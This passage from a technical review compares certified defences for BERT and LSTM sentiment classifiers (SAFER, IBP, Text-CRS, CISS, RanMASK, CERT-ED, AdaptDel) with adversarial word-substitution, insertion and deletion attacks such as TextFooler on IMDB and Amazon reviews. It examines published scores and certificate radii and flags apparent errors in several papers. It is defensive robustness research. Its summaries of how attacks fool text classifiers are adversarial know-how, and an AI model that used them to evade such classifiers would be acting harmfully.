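Other researchers have attacked SAFER on IMDB and found very different scores. The highest comes from Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*. They proposed ADFAR, which detects altered texts and randomly rewords them with more common synonyms, and they used SAFER as a baseline. The table shows all four results for SAFER with BERT under TextFooler:

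| Test | Year | Limits on the attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 2021 | Not stated | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Hoang and colleagues | 2023 | Same as Li and colleagues | 92.1 | 50.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 2021 | At most 10% of words, and others | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| Moon and colleagues | 2023 | Default settings of an attack library | 91.8 | 23.8 |

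All four attacks are called TextFooler, but accuracy under attack differs by 64 points across the four tests. Clean accuracy differs by less than a point.

The theorem would require a score above 87.35%, and only the 88.1% meets that requirement. Bao and colleagues started from the code that Ye and colleagues released, so they may have kept the original synonym lists, which, like TextFooler's, come from counter-fitted vectors. But they also made "necessary modifications" that they don't describe, and they don't state the number of altered copies or the voting rule. They describe SAFER as averaging its outputs over the altered copies, which could mean averaging votes or scores.

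Their timings show that they didn't use 5,000 copies, at least not in the speed test. SAFER took 27.6 milliseconds per short film-review sentence, compared with 15.7 for plain BERT, and classifying thousands of copies would have taken far longer. So the 88.1% is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it. ADFAR, which has no certificate, scored higher in their tests, at 89.2%, and DISP, also uncertified, reached 82.0%.

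Hoang and colleagues used the attack limits of Li and colleagues but measured a score for SAFER that was 11 points higher. With 1,000 reviews per test, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Their undefended BERT scored 11.9%, close to the 10.3% in the earlier benchmark, so the attacks were probably similar in strength. The difference probably comes from how Hoang and colleagues built or ran SAFER. They don't give its voting rule or number of copies. SAFER took 1,772 seconds to classify the IMDB test set, about 24 times as long as the 75 seconds for plain BERT, which is consistent with a few dozen copies at most. With RoBERTa as the base classifier, SAFER's score rose to 63.6%.

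Moon and colleagues removed the limits on the attack, which helps to explain their low score. In their speed test on another task, SAFER took no longer than an ordinary model, not counting the time to prepare the copies. A vote over many copies would normally take longer, so they may have classified only one copy per text. If so, their 23.8% is the score of yet another classifier.

The certified accuracy reported for a method also varies between papers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports 69.20% for SAFER on IMDB, 18 points lower than the original work. It allows only a 0.1% chance of error per review, compared with 1% in the original, but with 5,000 copies this would increase the safety margin only from 0.046 to 0.055, too little to explain most of the drop. Different synonym lists or a differently trained base classifier are more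 likely causes. Anyone comparing an attack score with SAFER's certified accuracy has to specify which version of SAFER they mean.

### Do the two measures rank defenses alike?

FreeLB++, the defense with the best scores in the IMDB benchmark, has no certificate. It is Li and colleagues' own variant of an earlier training method, FreeLB. During training, FreeLB repeatedly shifts the word vectors in the direction that most increases the loss, and the network learns to classify the shifted text correctly. FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit on the total size of the shift and takes more search steps.

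| Defense, with BERT on IMDB | Certificate available | TextFooler (%) | TextBugger (%) | BERT-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | No | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| SAFER | Yes | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| FreeLB | No | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| RanMASK | Yes | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| None | No | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

Having a certificate is a poor predictor of how methods rank under attack here. SAFER is second under all three attacks, but RanMASK does worse than FreeLB under two of them. FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy, because nobody in this comparison tried to certify it.

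FreeLB++'s lead over SAFER is less certain than Li and colleagues suggest. They write that FreeLB++ beats all existing methods "by a large margin" under every attack, but its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack is 1.4 points, or 14 reviews in 1,000, which could be due to the choice of reviews. The 5.8-point lead under TextFooler is harder to explain that way, but it could still depend on the training run. When Moon and colleagues trained BERT with the original FreeLB from three different random starts, accuracy under attack ranged from 0.5% to 10.5%. They left FreeLB++ out of their comparison because of a reported problem reproducing its results.

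The ranking also depends on whether SAFER combines its copies by averaging or voting. On AG News under TextFooler, SAFER scored 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting, compared with 51.5% for FreeLB++. The same choice reverses the order of the two certified methods, because RanMASK at its 90% setting scored 37.9% with averaging and 47.9% with voting.

None of these rankings establishes which model is more robust, because all the attack scores are upper bounds. SAFER's 87.35% is higher than FreeLB++'s 45.3%, but that doesn't show SAFER is more robust either, because the two figures concern different edits.

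### May a defender assume that the attacker's synonyms are known?

Li and colleagues argue that this assumption is unrealistic because a defender can't restrict which synonyms an attacker uses. They recommend that future tests deny the defender access to the attacker's lists, and Hoang and colleagues and Moon and colleagues agree. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, sharing the lists raised the scores of all three defenses tested this way: SAFER by 14.8 points, ASCC by 10.8, and DNE, which trains networks in a similar way to ASCC, by 16.2. Scores from tests with shared lists could therefore overstate how well such defenses cope with an unfamiliar attacker.

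A certificate still needs some limit on the edits. If an attacker could replace every word with any other, they could turn a positive review into a negative one of the same length. A classifier would then be robust only if it gave both reviews the same label. Ye and colleagues frame their problem as an attack with a given synonym table, and note that certification is hard even when the table is known. On this view, the table specifies which edits should leave the label unchanged, and isn't a prediction of what attackers will do.

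The defender also doesn't need the attacker's exact list, only a longer one that includes all the attacker's words, and the word vectors behind TextFooler are public. In the AG News tests, switching to the attacker's lists lowered the three defenses' clean accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. But with a longer list, the certificate has to cover more substitutions, so certified accuracy may fall. The list also can't include every word that a language model might suggest in context. RanMASK needs no list because it limits how many words may change instead of which words may replace them.

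Both sides have a point. To prove robustness, a defender has to state the allowed edits, so knowing them is part of the problem definition. Li and colleagues' rule is better suited to choosing a defense for a public website, where attackers may ignore the list of allowed edits. The 87.35% does not carry over to that setting, and the 39.5% is not a counterexample to the theorem.

Ye and colleagues left attacks that use words outside the list to future work. As a simple start, they suggested adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set. This would cover replacements that the model treats as unknown, but not familiar words missing from the defender's list. The benchmark's separate synonym lists allowed replacements of the second kind.

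## What do the Amazon results show, and how do they compare with IMDB?

Researchers have tested fewer certified classifiers on Amazon reviews than on IMDB, and the published certified scores on Amazon range from 12% to 95%. The low scores come from a task with five labels and the high ones from a task with two, but what counts as certified also differs between the two groups.

### The five-label task

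In 2020, Ye and colleagues tested SAFER and the two IBP methods on both IMDB and Amazon reviews. The attacker could replace every word that has a synonym.

| Method | IMDB, two labels: certified (%) | Amazon, five labels: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| IBP of Jia and colleagues | 79.74 | 14.00 |
| IBP of Huang and colleagues | 78.74 | 12.36 |

SAFER certified about 710 more of the 6,500 Amazon reviews than the better IBP method did. Sampling error is only about one percentage point with a sample that large. On IMDB, SAFER certified about 18 more reviews out of 1,250, which could be chance. The Amazon results are therefore much better evidence that SAFER can certify more reviews than IBP, although neither method did well.

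If the five labels are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same label would score 20%, which is above both IBP results and five points below SAFER's 25%. Ye and colleagues don't say how common each label is in their sample. If any label makes up more than a quarter of it, a classifier that always gives that label would beat SAFER too.

The IBP networks' low scores are surprising, because IBP training is designed to make the proof succeed. A network that gave every review the same label would have had a higher certified accuracy. But training also rewards correct classification of the original reviews, which discourages such a constant answer. The result was apparently a compromise in which the networks kept using words that an attacker can change, and the proof failed on most reviews.

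Ye and colleagues give no clean accuracy and no accuracy under attack for Amazon, so it is unclear whether SAFER's certified accuracy of 24.92% is low because the classifier mislabels many reviews or because few of its correct labels can be certified. It could label 30% of reviews correctly and be certified on most of those, or label 60% correctly and be certified on fewer than half. They also compared sizes of the perturbation set only on IMDB, so their default of 100 words may not be the best choice for Amazon.

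### Why five labels make certification harder

Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is usually lower with five labels than with two. A four-star review and a five-star review may differ only in whether they say "good" or "great". Smoothing swaps such words at random, and IBP puts them in the same box, so both methods make it harder for the classifier to tell the two ratings apart. Such a swap might even change the rating a human reader would expect, so it is less clear that the classifier should keep its answer.

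With more labels, the vote is harder to certify because the correct label tends to get a smaller share, and most of the other votes probably go to a neighboring rating. The number of labels doesn't in itself make certification harder. If 60% of the random copies vote for the correct label, its lead is 20 points when there is only one other label, and 50 points when there are four others that get 10% each.

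Suppose the classifier gives four stars to 65% of the copies of a review, five stars to 30% and other ratings to the remaining 5%. Four stars leads by 0.35, which SAFER's safety margin for five labels reduces to about 0.30. If every replaceable word has an overlap of 0.99, SAFER can certify the review only if it has at most 16 replaceable words. With a lead of 0.90, the limit would be 55.

With IBP, a single neighboring rating whose range overlaps the correct label's is enough to make the proof fail.

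### The two-label task

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used Amazon reviews labeled only positive or negative. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested HotFlip.) Its method, also called Text-CRS, is a form of randomized smoothing. Unlike SAFER, it draws close synonyms more often than distant ones when it makes the random copies. It also has versions for edits that reorder, insert or delete words.

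They compared Text-CRS with SAFER and with CISS, a method that adds random noise to a vector representing the whole text. Each test used 500 reviews, with 100,000 random copies per review and a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. These are the results for synonym swaps at the lowest of three noise levels:

| Reviews | Model | Clean, undefended (%) | SAFER, certified (%) | CISS, certified (%) | Text-CRS, certified (%) |
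|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | LSTM | 89.82 | 82.8 | – | 82.6 |
| Amazon | BERT | 94.35 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 93.6 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 86.17 | 77.8 | – | 84.0 |
| IMDB | BERT | 91.52 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 |

With two labels, Amazon is no harder than IMDB. SAFER scored about four points higher on Amazon with BERT and five points higher with the LSTM. One likely reason is that the Amazon reviews are shorter, averaging 81 words compared with 215 for IMDB, so an attacker has fewer words to change. Something other than the reviews must therefore explain most of why SAFER scored only 24.92% in 2020. The extra labels are an obvious candidate, but the model and the standard for certification also changed.

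Text-CRS was more accurate than SAFER and CISS in all but two settings, though Zhang and colleagues write that it was more accurate "in all the settings". SAFER was ahead by one review on Amazon with the LSTM at low noise, and CISS scored 84.0% to Text-CRS's 78.8% on IMDB with BERT at high noise. On Amazon with BERT, Text-CRS was ahead of SAFER by 17 reviews out of 500.

### What do these certificates cover?

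Zhang and colleagues give no certified radius for these scores. Their procedure certifies a prediction whenever there is enough statistical confidence that more than half of all random copies would get the same label, however small the resulting radius. The scores are therefore probably for a radius close to zero.

The clean accuracies support this reading because they are close to the certified accuracies, and a proof that covered large changes would normally fail on more of the correctly labeled reviews. On Amazon with BERT at low noise, the smoothed Text-CRS classifier has a clean accuracy of 93.91% and a certified accuracy of 93.6%. The version for reordered words has a clean accuracy of 94.11% and a certified accuracy of 94.8%. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same reviews, so the clean figures must come from a different sample.

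For synonym swaps, the radius is a sum of ranks. Replacing a word with its nearest synonym uses up 1, and replacing it with its fourth-nearest uses up 4. Let $p$ be the proven minimum share of votes for the winning label, so that the runner-up has at most $1-p$. The radius is then

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\log\frac{p}{1-p},\; -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)\right\}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{5}{s},$$

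where $s$ is the length of the synonym list from which the method draws its copies. Zhang and colleagues used lists of 50 words for low noise, 100 for medium and 250 for high. The formula gives these radii:

| Minimum share of votes | Radius at low noise | Radius at high noise |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 95% | 23 | 115 |
| 99.993% (all 100,000 copies agree) | 88.9 | 444 |

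These rows set no minimum radius for counting a review as certified. At low noise, a review for which 51% of the copies agree on the label has a radius of 0.2, which is too small to cover one swap. When all the copies agree, the certificate covers up to 88 swaps to nearest synonyms or 22 swaps to fourth-nearest ones. The 2020 SAFER certificates (Ye et al.) cover swaps to any listed synonym at every position at once. SAFER's 90.2% on two-label Amazon reviews and its 24.92% on five-label ones therefore differ in what they certify as well as in the number of labels.

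The radii also explain why low noise looks best for synonym swaps in most of these tests. More noise makes the copies harder to classify and lowers Text-CRS's certified accuracy on Amazon with BERT from 93.6% to 87.6%, but the same vote then gives a radius five times as large. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing more noise to cover a wider range of edits, and their plots show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows.

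SAFER's scores in this comparison seem to have the same problem. In Ye and colleagues' IMDB tests with a convolutional network, enlarging the perturbation sets from 50 to 100 words raised certified accuracy. In the rerun with BERT, going from low to medium noise lowered it from 86.4% to 82.8%, and clean accuracy also tends to fall as noise increases. The two tests used different models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

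The Text-CRS proof for synonym swaps puts a word's synonyms in a fixed order and treats a swap as a move along that list. But if an attacker has replaced "good" with "excellent", the method receives only "excellent" and draws its copies from that word's list, which may contain different words in a different order. SAFER's proof accounts for this by measuring how much the perturbation sets overlap. The Text-CRS formula has no term for this overlap, so its guarantee seems to require lists that match more closely than real ones do.

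The certificates for the other edits can be narrow too. For reordering, the radius is the total number of places that words move. At low noise, it can't exceed an eighth of the text's length after padding, or 25 if that length is 200 words. Swapping two neighboring words moves each by one place, for a total of 2, so the certificate covers at most 12 such swaps. For insertions, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a radius of 2 protects BERT against about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words, and about 11% of those drawn from the fifty closest. At low noise, the insertion radius is only 1.9 even when the vote is unanimous.

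### Attacks on one model, tested on another

Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks on Amazon reviews, but only against undefended models. TextFooler failed against BERT on 15.38% of the reviews it attacked, and against the LSTM on 0.09%. On IMDB the figures were 21.81% and 0.00%. If the attack skipped reviews that were already misclassified, BERT's accuracy under attack was about 14.5% on Amazon and 20.0% on IMDB. The IMDB figure is close to the 20.1% that Ye and colleagues measured in 2020.

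To test the defended models, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,000 altered texts that had fooled the undefended model, for each attack, and gave 500 of them to each defense. These are transferred attacks. The undefended model scores 0% on these texts because they were selected for fooling it. For TextFooler, the defended models scored as follows:

| Reviews | Model | SAFER (%) | CISS (%) | Text-CRS (%) |
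|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | LSTM | 82.4 | – | 83.4 |
| Amazon | BERT | 87.0 | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 82.0 | – | 84.6 |
| IMDB | BERT | 83.8 | 25.6 | 84.4 |

The difference between 0% and 87.0% overstates what SAFER contributes. TextFooler chose each swap using the undefended BERT's confidence, and a swap that exploits a quirk of one network may not affect another. A second undefended BERT, trained from a different random start, would probably also classify some of these texts correctly. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a control, so we can't tell how much of the 87.0% is due to smoothing.

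A direct attack would search for weaknesses in the defended model. When other researchers directly attacked a BERT model defended with SAFER on IMDB, three of four tests gave scores between 24% and 51%, far below the 83.8% here. The settings differ, but a large drop is unsurprising when an attacker can query the target model.

Transferred attacks can still reveal real failures of a defended model, including errors in a certificate if it covers the altered text.

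Zhang and colleagues call the scores in the table certified accuracy, but the certificates apply to the altered reviews. They guarantee that small further changes to an altered review won't change the label. They don't show that the original review was certified against TextFooler's edits, which is what certified accuracy normally measures.

Zhang and colleagues report that Text-CRS's average certified accuracy over five attacks is 64% higher than SAFER's, but they count SAFER as 0% on the four attacks for which it has no certificates. On TextFooler alone, averaged over all their models and collections, Text-CRS scores 88.0% and SAFER scores 86.5%.

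### The odd result for CISS

CISS scored 25.6% on the transferred IMDB texts, although Zhang and colleagues certified it on 82.4% to 84.8% of IMDB reviews, depending on the noise level. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which introduced CISS in 2022, reports 76.45%.

CISS combines the two kinds of proof. A shallow convolutional network first turns the review into a vector, and IBP calculates how far the allowed swaps can move this vector at most. CISS then adds random noise to the vector many times and takes a vote among BERT's answers. The vote gives a radius within which the winning label can't change, and CISS certifies the review if this radius is at least the distance from IBP. The IBP intervals only have to pass through the shallow network, not through all of BERT's layers.

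The 2022 certificates cover every combination of listed synonyms. The same tests include the attack that the ASCC defense trains against, with the harmful points it finds converted back into words:

| Method | IMDB: certified (%) | IMDB: under attack (%) | Yelp: certified (%) | Yelp: under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | 76.45 | 78.29 | 90.58 | 91.72 |
| IBP | 68.60 | 74.80 | 83.81 | 84.45 |
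| SAFER | 69.20 | 69.20 | 80.63 | 80.63 |

CISS's certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by less than two points on both IMDB and Amazon. SAFER's two scores match to two decimal places on both. This would mean the attack succeeded on every review that SAFER classified correctly but couldn't certify, which is unlikely for a bound as loose as SAFER's. The attack column may just be a copy of the certified scores.

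The choice of reviews can't explain the drop to 25.6%. TextFooler fooled the undefended BERT on about 71.6% of all IMDB reviews, and CISS failed to certify 15.2% at low noise. If CISS's certificates covered TextFooler's edits, it would fail on at most 15.2/71.6, or about 21%, of the altered texts, even if TextFooler had successfully altered every uncertified review. In the test it failed on 74%. Using the certified accuracy from 2022 raises the limit only to 33%.

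One possible reason is that the certificates didn't cover the edits. TextFooler may have used synonyms outside CISS's list, and the certified scores in the 2023 comparison may be for a radius near zero. But CISS also scored only 24.8% on reordered IMDB texts, 31.6% and 33.0% on texts with inserted words, and 29.8% on texts with deleted words, all below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

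Scores this far below 50% on a two-label task suggest a mistake in the test. If the program had swapped the positive and negative labels for these texts, the correct scores would be 74.4%, 75.2%, 68.4%, 67.0% and 70.2%. These are within 4 points of CISS's Amazon scores against the same five attacks (75.4%, 88.0%, 67.8%, 70.4% and 74.0%), except for the reordering attack, where the gap is 12.8 points. Swapped labels are only a guess, and a faulty training run or many abstentions could also have lowered the scores. Until someone repeats the test, the 25.6% score is weak evidence against CISS.

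The Amazon result doesn't need that explanation. By the same calculation, CISS should have scored at least about 80% on the TextFooler texts, but it scored 75.4%. Sampling error or a few synonyms outside the list could account for the difference.

### All the Amazon scores

A limited search found no Amazon scores from 2025 or 2026, so the figures below date from 2020 and 2023, and the newest model is BERT. Cells with three numbers give results for low, medium and high noise. The five-label certificates hold even if every word is replaced with any of its listed synonyms, but the two-label scores have no stated radius. Ye and colleagues don't name the network for the five-label task, but it was probably the convolutional network they used on IMDB.

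| Labels | Model | Allowed edits | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Probably convolutional | Synonyms | SAFER | Not reported | 24.92 |
| 5 | Probably convolutional | Synonyms | IBP of Jia and colleagues | Not reported | 14.00 |
| 5 | Probably convolutional | Synonyms | IBP of Huang and colleagues | Not reported | 12.36 |
| 2 | LSTM | None | Undefended | 89.82 | – |
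| 2 | LSTM | Synonyms | SAFER | Not reported | 82.8 / 80.0 / 80.2 |
| 2 | LSTM | Synonyms | Text-CRS | 87.86 / 87.29 / 86.23 | 82.6 / 82.4 / 83.6 |
| 2 | LSTM | Reordering | Text-CRS | 88.59 / 88.44 / 88.36 | 87.2 / 85.8 / 88.4 |
| 2 | LSTM | Insertion | Text-CRS | 88.51 / 83.61 / 79.53 | 85.2 / 79.0 / 75.6 |
| 2 | LSTM | Deletion | Text-CRS | 88.71 / 88.62 / 88.10 | 88.8 / 88.8 / 87.2 |
| 2 | BERT | None | Undefended | 94.35 | – |
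| 2 | BERT | Synonyms | SAFER | Not reported | 90.2 / 86.4 / 86.2 |
| 2 | BERT | Synonyms | CISS | Not reported | 84.4 / 83.4 / 83.2 |
| 2 | BERT | Synonyms | Text-CRS | 93.91 / 93.07 / 91.62 | 93.6 / 90.2 / 87.6 |
| 2 | BERT | Reordering | Text-CRS | 94.11 / 94.27 / 94.30 | 94.8 / 93.6 / 93.8 |
| 2 | BERT | Insertion | Text-CRS | 94.64 / 94.43 / 92.89 | 94.4 / 92.6 / 89.0 |
| 2 | BERT | Deletion | Text-CRS | 94.73 / 94.49 / 93.84 | 93.8 / 91.8 / 88.6 |

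The attack scores are all for the two-label task. WordReorder shuffles several consecutive words, SynonymInsert adds synonyms of words already in the text, BAE-Insert adds words predicted by a language model, and InputReduction deletes unimportant words. Each attack targeted the undefended models directly, and the scores for those models are shares of the reviews attempted. All the other columns show transferred attacks. The last column is for the insertion version of Text-CRS, which Zhang and colleagues recommend when the type of attack is unknown. SAFER and CISS have certificates only for synonym swaps, so their scores for the other four attacks are plain accuracy.

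| Attack | Model | Undefended (%) | SAFER (%) | CISS (%) | Text-CRS, version for that edit (%) | Text-CRS, insertion version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | LSTM | 0.09 | 82.4 | – | 83.4 | 75.4 |
| TextFooler | BERT | 15.38 | 87.0 | 75.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 |
| WordReorder | LSTM | 54.16 | 78.0 | – | 91.2 | 83.6 |
| WordReorder | BERT | 5.29 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| SynonymInsert | LSTM | 61.25 | 64.0 | – | 71.8 | 71.8 |
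| SynonymInsert | BERT | 66.39 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| BAE-Insert | BERT | 9.30 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| InputReduction | LSTM | 30.85 | 71.2 | – | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| InputReduction | BERT | 41.68 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 74.4 |

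## Do the certified edits match the edits an attacker would make?

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same under a stated set of edits. If the set is too narrow, an attacker can use an edit outside it. But a set that is too wide includes edits that change what the review means, and the classifier is then guaranteed to keep its answer even when that answer has become wrong.

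The synonym certificates of Jia and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues are narrow. Misspelling "terrible" as "terrlble", deleting a word or adding one takes the review outside the set. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out that a single inserted word voids any certificate based on substitutions. (This is a different Huang from the one who adapted IBP to text.)

RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel let the attacker use any word, rather than only words from a list, but they allow only a few words to change.

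### A curve instead of a single score

With a limit on the number of edits, each review has its own certified radius $r_j$, the largest number of edits for which the proof succeeds. Certified accuracy then depends on the number of edits $d$ that one asks about:

$$\text{CertAcc}(d) = \text{share of reviews with a correct label and } r_j \ge d.$$

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five texts. The classifier mislabels two of them, and the other three have radii of 1, 2 and 3.

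| Edits allowed, $d$ | Texts that count | CertAcc($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

Papers often summarize this curve by the median certified radius, the largest $d$ at which at least half of the texts still count, which is 1 here. Leaving out the two mislabeled texts would raise it to 2, so Zeng and colleagues include them and rank them below every other text.

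Accuracy under attack also depends on $d$, because an attacker who may change more words can fool the classifier more often. The inequality between the two measures holds at each $d$ separately. If an attack with no limit on its edits left only one of the five texts correctly labeled, the 20% accuracy under attack would not contradict the 60% certified accuracy at one edit.

### Hiding words

RanMASK hides a fixed share of a text's words, chosen at random, behind the blank marker that BERT-like models already know from their training. The copies then vote, as in SAFER. If a copy hides every word that the attacker changed, it looks the same as a copy of the original. For a text of $h$ words with $k$ left visible, the share of copies that show at least one of $d$ changed words is

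$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

Edits can change the classifier's vote only on copies where a changed word is visible. In a 40-word text with four words visible in each copy, one changed word appears in 10% of the copies, and at least one of five changed words appears in 43%. The proof doesn't depend on what the new words are, so it covers synonyms, typos and nonsense. It doesn't cover insertions or deletions, which change the length of the text.

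If the correct label gets a share $p$ of the votes, $p - \Delta > 0.5$ is enough for a certificate. Zeng and colleagues use a weaker test, $p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$, where $\beta$ is the share of correct votes among the copies that show a changed word. They estimate $\beta$ by averaging over randomly chosen positions, although an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. They find that the estimate is close to $p$ and use $p$ instead.

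Suppose each copy shows a tenth of the words and the classifier labels 56% of the copies "positive". With $\beta = 0.56$, the test gives 0.56 − 0.056 = 0.504, which is enough to certify the review against a one-word change. Now suppose the classifier labels every copy that shows "superb" as "positive". Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" could turn all of those labels negative, leaving 46% of the copies labeled "positive". Setting $\beta$ to 1 would avoid this error and make the certificates somewhat smaller.

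The published RanMASK radii also seem to be one too high. Zeng and colleagues' procedure raises the radius $d$ until the test fails, then returns that value instead of the last one that passed. They report that over half of the short film-review texts in SST2 are robust to any change of one word when RanMASK hides 30% of the words. This is impossible under their own formula, because about 70% of the masked copies show any given word, and an attacker who changes that word could control all of those votes. When Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on AG News, they got median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at three masking rates, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5.

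With that correction, Zeng and colleagues' main claims cover four changed words instead of five on AG News, and one instead of two on SST2. The SST2 claim also requires hiding 70% or 80% of the words, which lowers clean accuracy to 83.3% or 81.4%. For their attacks on SST2, they used the version that hides 30% of the words, which has a clean accuracy of 92.4% but can't be certified against even one changed word. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 12.9% with voting, and 23.4% when a language model helped choose which words to hide.

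### Deleting words

CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and the base classifier labels what remains. With 90% deletion, an average IMDB review of 231 words shrinks to about 23. The certificate limits the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. A copy loses all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the original review could have produced that copy just as easily. At most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the votes can therefore change. As with SAFER, the correct label stays ahead if its lead is more than twice this share. Solving for $r$ gives the radius:

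$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}}\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{lead}}{2}\right) \right\rfloor.$$

The same reasoning covers insertions and deletions. If the attacker inserts a word, any copy from which that word is deleted could also have come from the original review. If the attacker deletes a word, the copies match those of the original review from which the same word was deleted. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, so one radius holds for any mixture of the three edits. With 90% deletion, a lead of 0.5 gives a radius of 2, and a lead of 0.9 gives 5.

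The formula also limits how large $r$ can be. The lead cannot exceed 1, so $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ has to stay above one half even if the vote is unanimous. The next table compares this limit, calculated for 4,000 copies and 95% confidence, with the 2024 results on the full IMDB test set. The base classifier, RoBERTa, labels 93.47% of the reviews correctly without smoothing.

| Words deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | Median certified radius | Highest possible radius |
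|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 93.16 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 93.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 89.60 | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 88.26 | 2 | 6 |
| 95% | 85.58 | 3 | 13 |
| 99% | 68.02 | 6 | 68 |

With 90% deletion, the certified-accuracy curve starts at 88% for zero edits, is at least 50% at two edits and no higher than 50% at three, and reaches zero at seven. (This assumes that mislabeled reviews count as having radius zero, as in the team's later work.)

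On IMDB, RanMASK's reported median radius was 2 whether it hid 90% or 95% of the words. Its clean accuracy was 86.87% at 90% but exactly 50.00% at 95%, the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Huang and colleagues also worked out what the Text-CRS certificates for insertion and deletion mean in edit distance. Text-CRS measures how far words move. Deleting the first of $n$ words moves the other $n-1$ forward by one place each and sends the deleted word's slot to the end, for a total of $2(n-1)$ places. The reordering radius is never more than $n$, so for texts longer than two words the certificate doesn't cover every deletion of one word. This calculation assumes that the text fills the network's whole input. In a short review followed by padding, a deletion moves words fewer places in total, so the certificate may cover some deletions. Even so, high certified accuracy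 for "deletion" on Amazon reviews doesn't rule out a successful attack that deletes one word.

### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed deletion rate suits some reviews better than others. With 90% deletion, a 1,000-word review keeps 100 words, more than the classifier needs, while a 50-word review keeps five. The same team's AdaptDel, from November 2025, raises the rate for long reviews. On IMDB it deletes a share

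$$\max\left(0.90,\; 1 - \frac{23}{\text{number of words}}\right),$$

so a review of average length or longer keeps about 23 words. For a 1,000-word review the rate is 97.7%, which raises the ceiling from six edits to nearly 30.

The proof is harder because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. Copies of a given length then become more or less likely. Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the correct votes came from the copies that become rarest, and calculate how many of those votes could remain. They repeat the calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements at each radius. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups reviews by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

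| Method on IMDB | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 86.87 | 2.33 |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | 88.26 | 2.35 |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% deleted | 87.99 | 2.86 |
| AdaptDel+ | 88.06 | 2.77 |

On IMDB, AdaptDel improves modestly on CERT-ED. For the median review, AdaptDel's certificate covers about twice as many texts as CERT-ED's, and AdaptDel+'s covers fewer. Most of AdaptDel's gain comes from the longest quarter of the reviews. Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts covered, but that figure comes from spam and unreliable-news detection. Raising the minimum deletion rate to 95% increases the mean radius on IMDB to 4.26 and lowers clean accuracy to 85.25%.

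None of these tests includes Amazon reviews. The closest substitute for the five-label Amazon task is a set of Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. CERT-ED labeled 58.57% of them correctly, compared with 69.25% for the undefended model, and at least half of the reviews had a certified radius of zero.

### What the attacks found

Huang and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers twice. In 2024 they used 1,000 IMDB reviews and stopped each attack after ten minutes. In 2025 they used 200 reviews and allowed two hours, but no more than 3,000 queries. Both tests count an attack that runs out of time as one that the classifier survived. Besides TextFooler and BERT-Attack, they used Clare and BAE-I, which can insert words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters inside words. All scores are accuracy under attack, in percent:

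| Attack | Undefended, 2024 | RanMASK, 2024 | CERT-ED, 2024 | RanMASK, 2025 | CERT-ED, 2025 | AdaptDel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | 50.3 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| BAE-I | 28.1 | 81.9 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 9.2 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| TextFooler | 8.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 48.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 30.0 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

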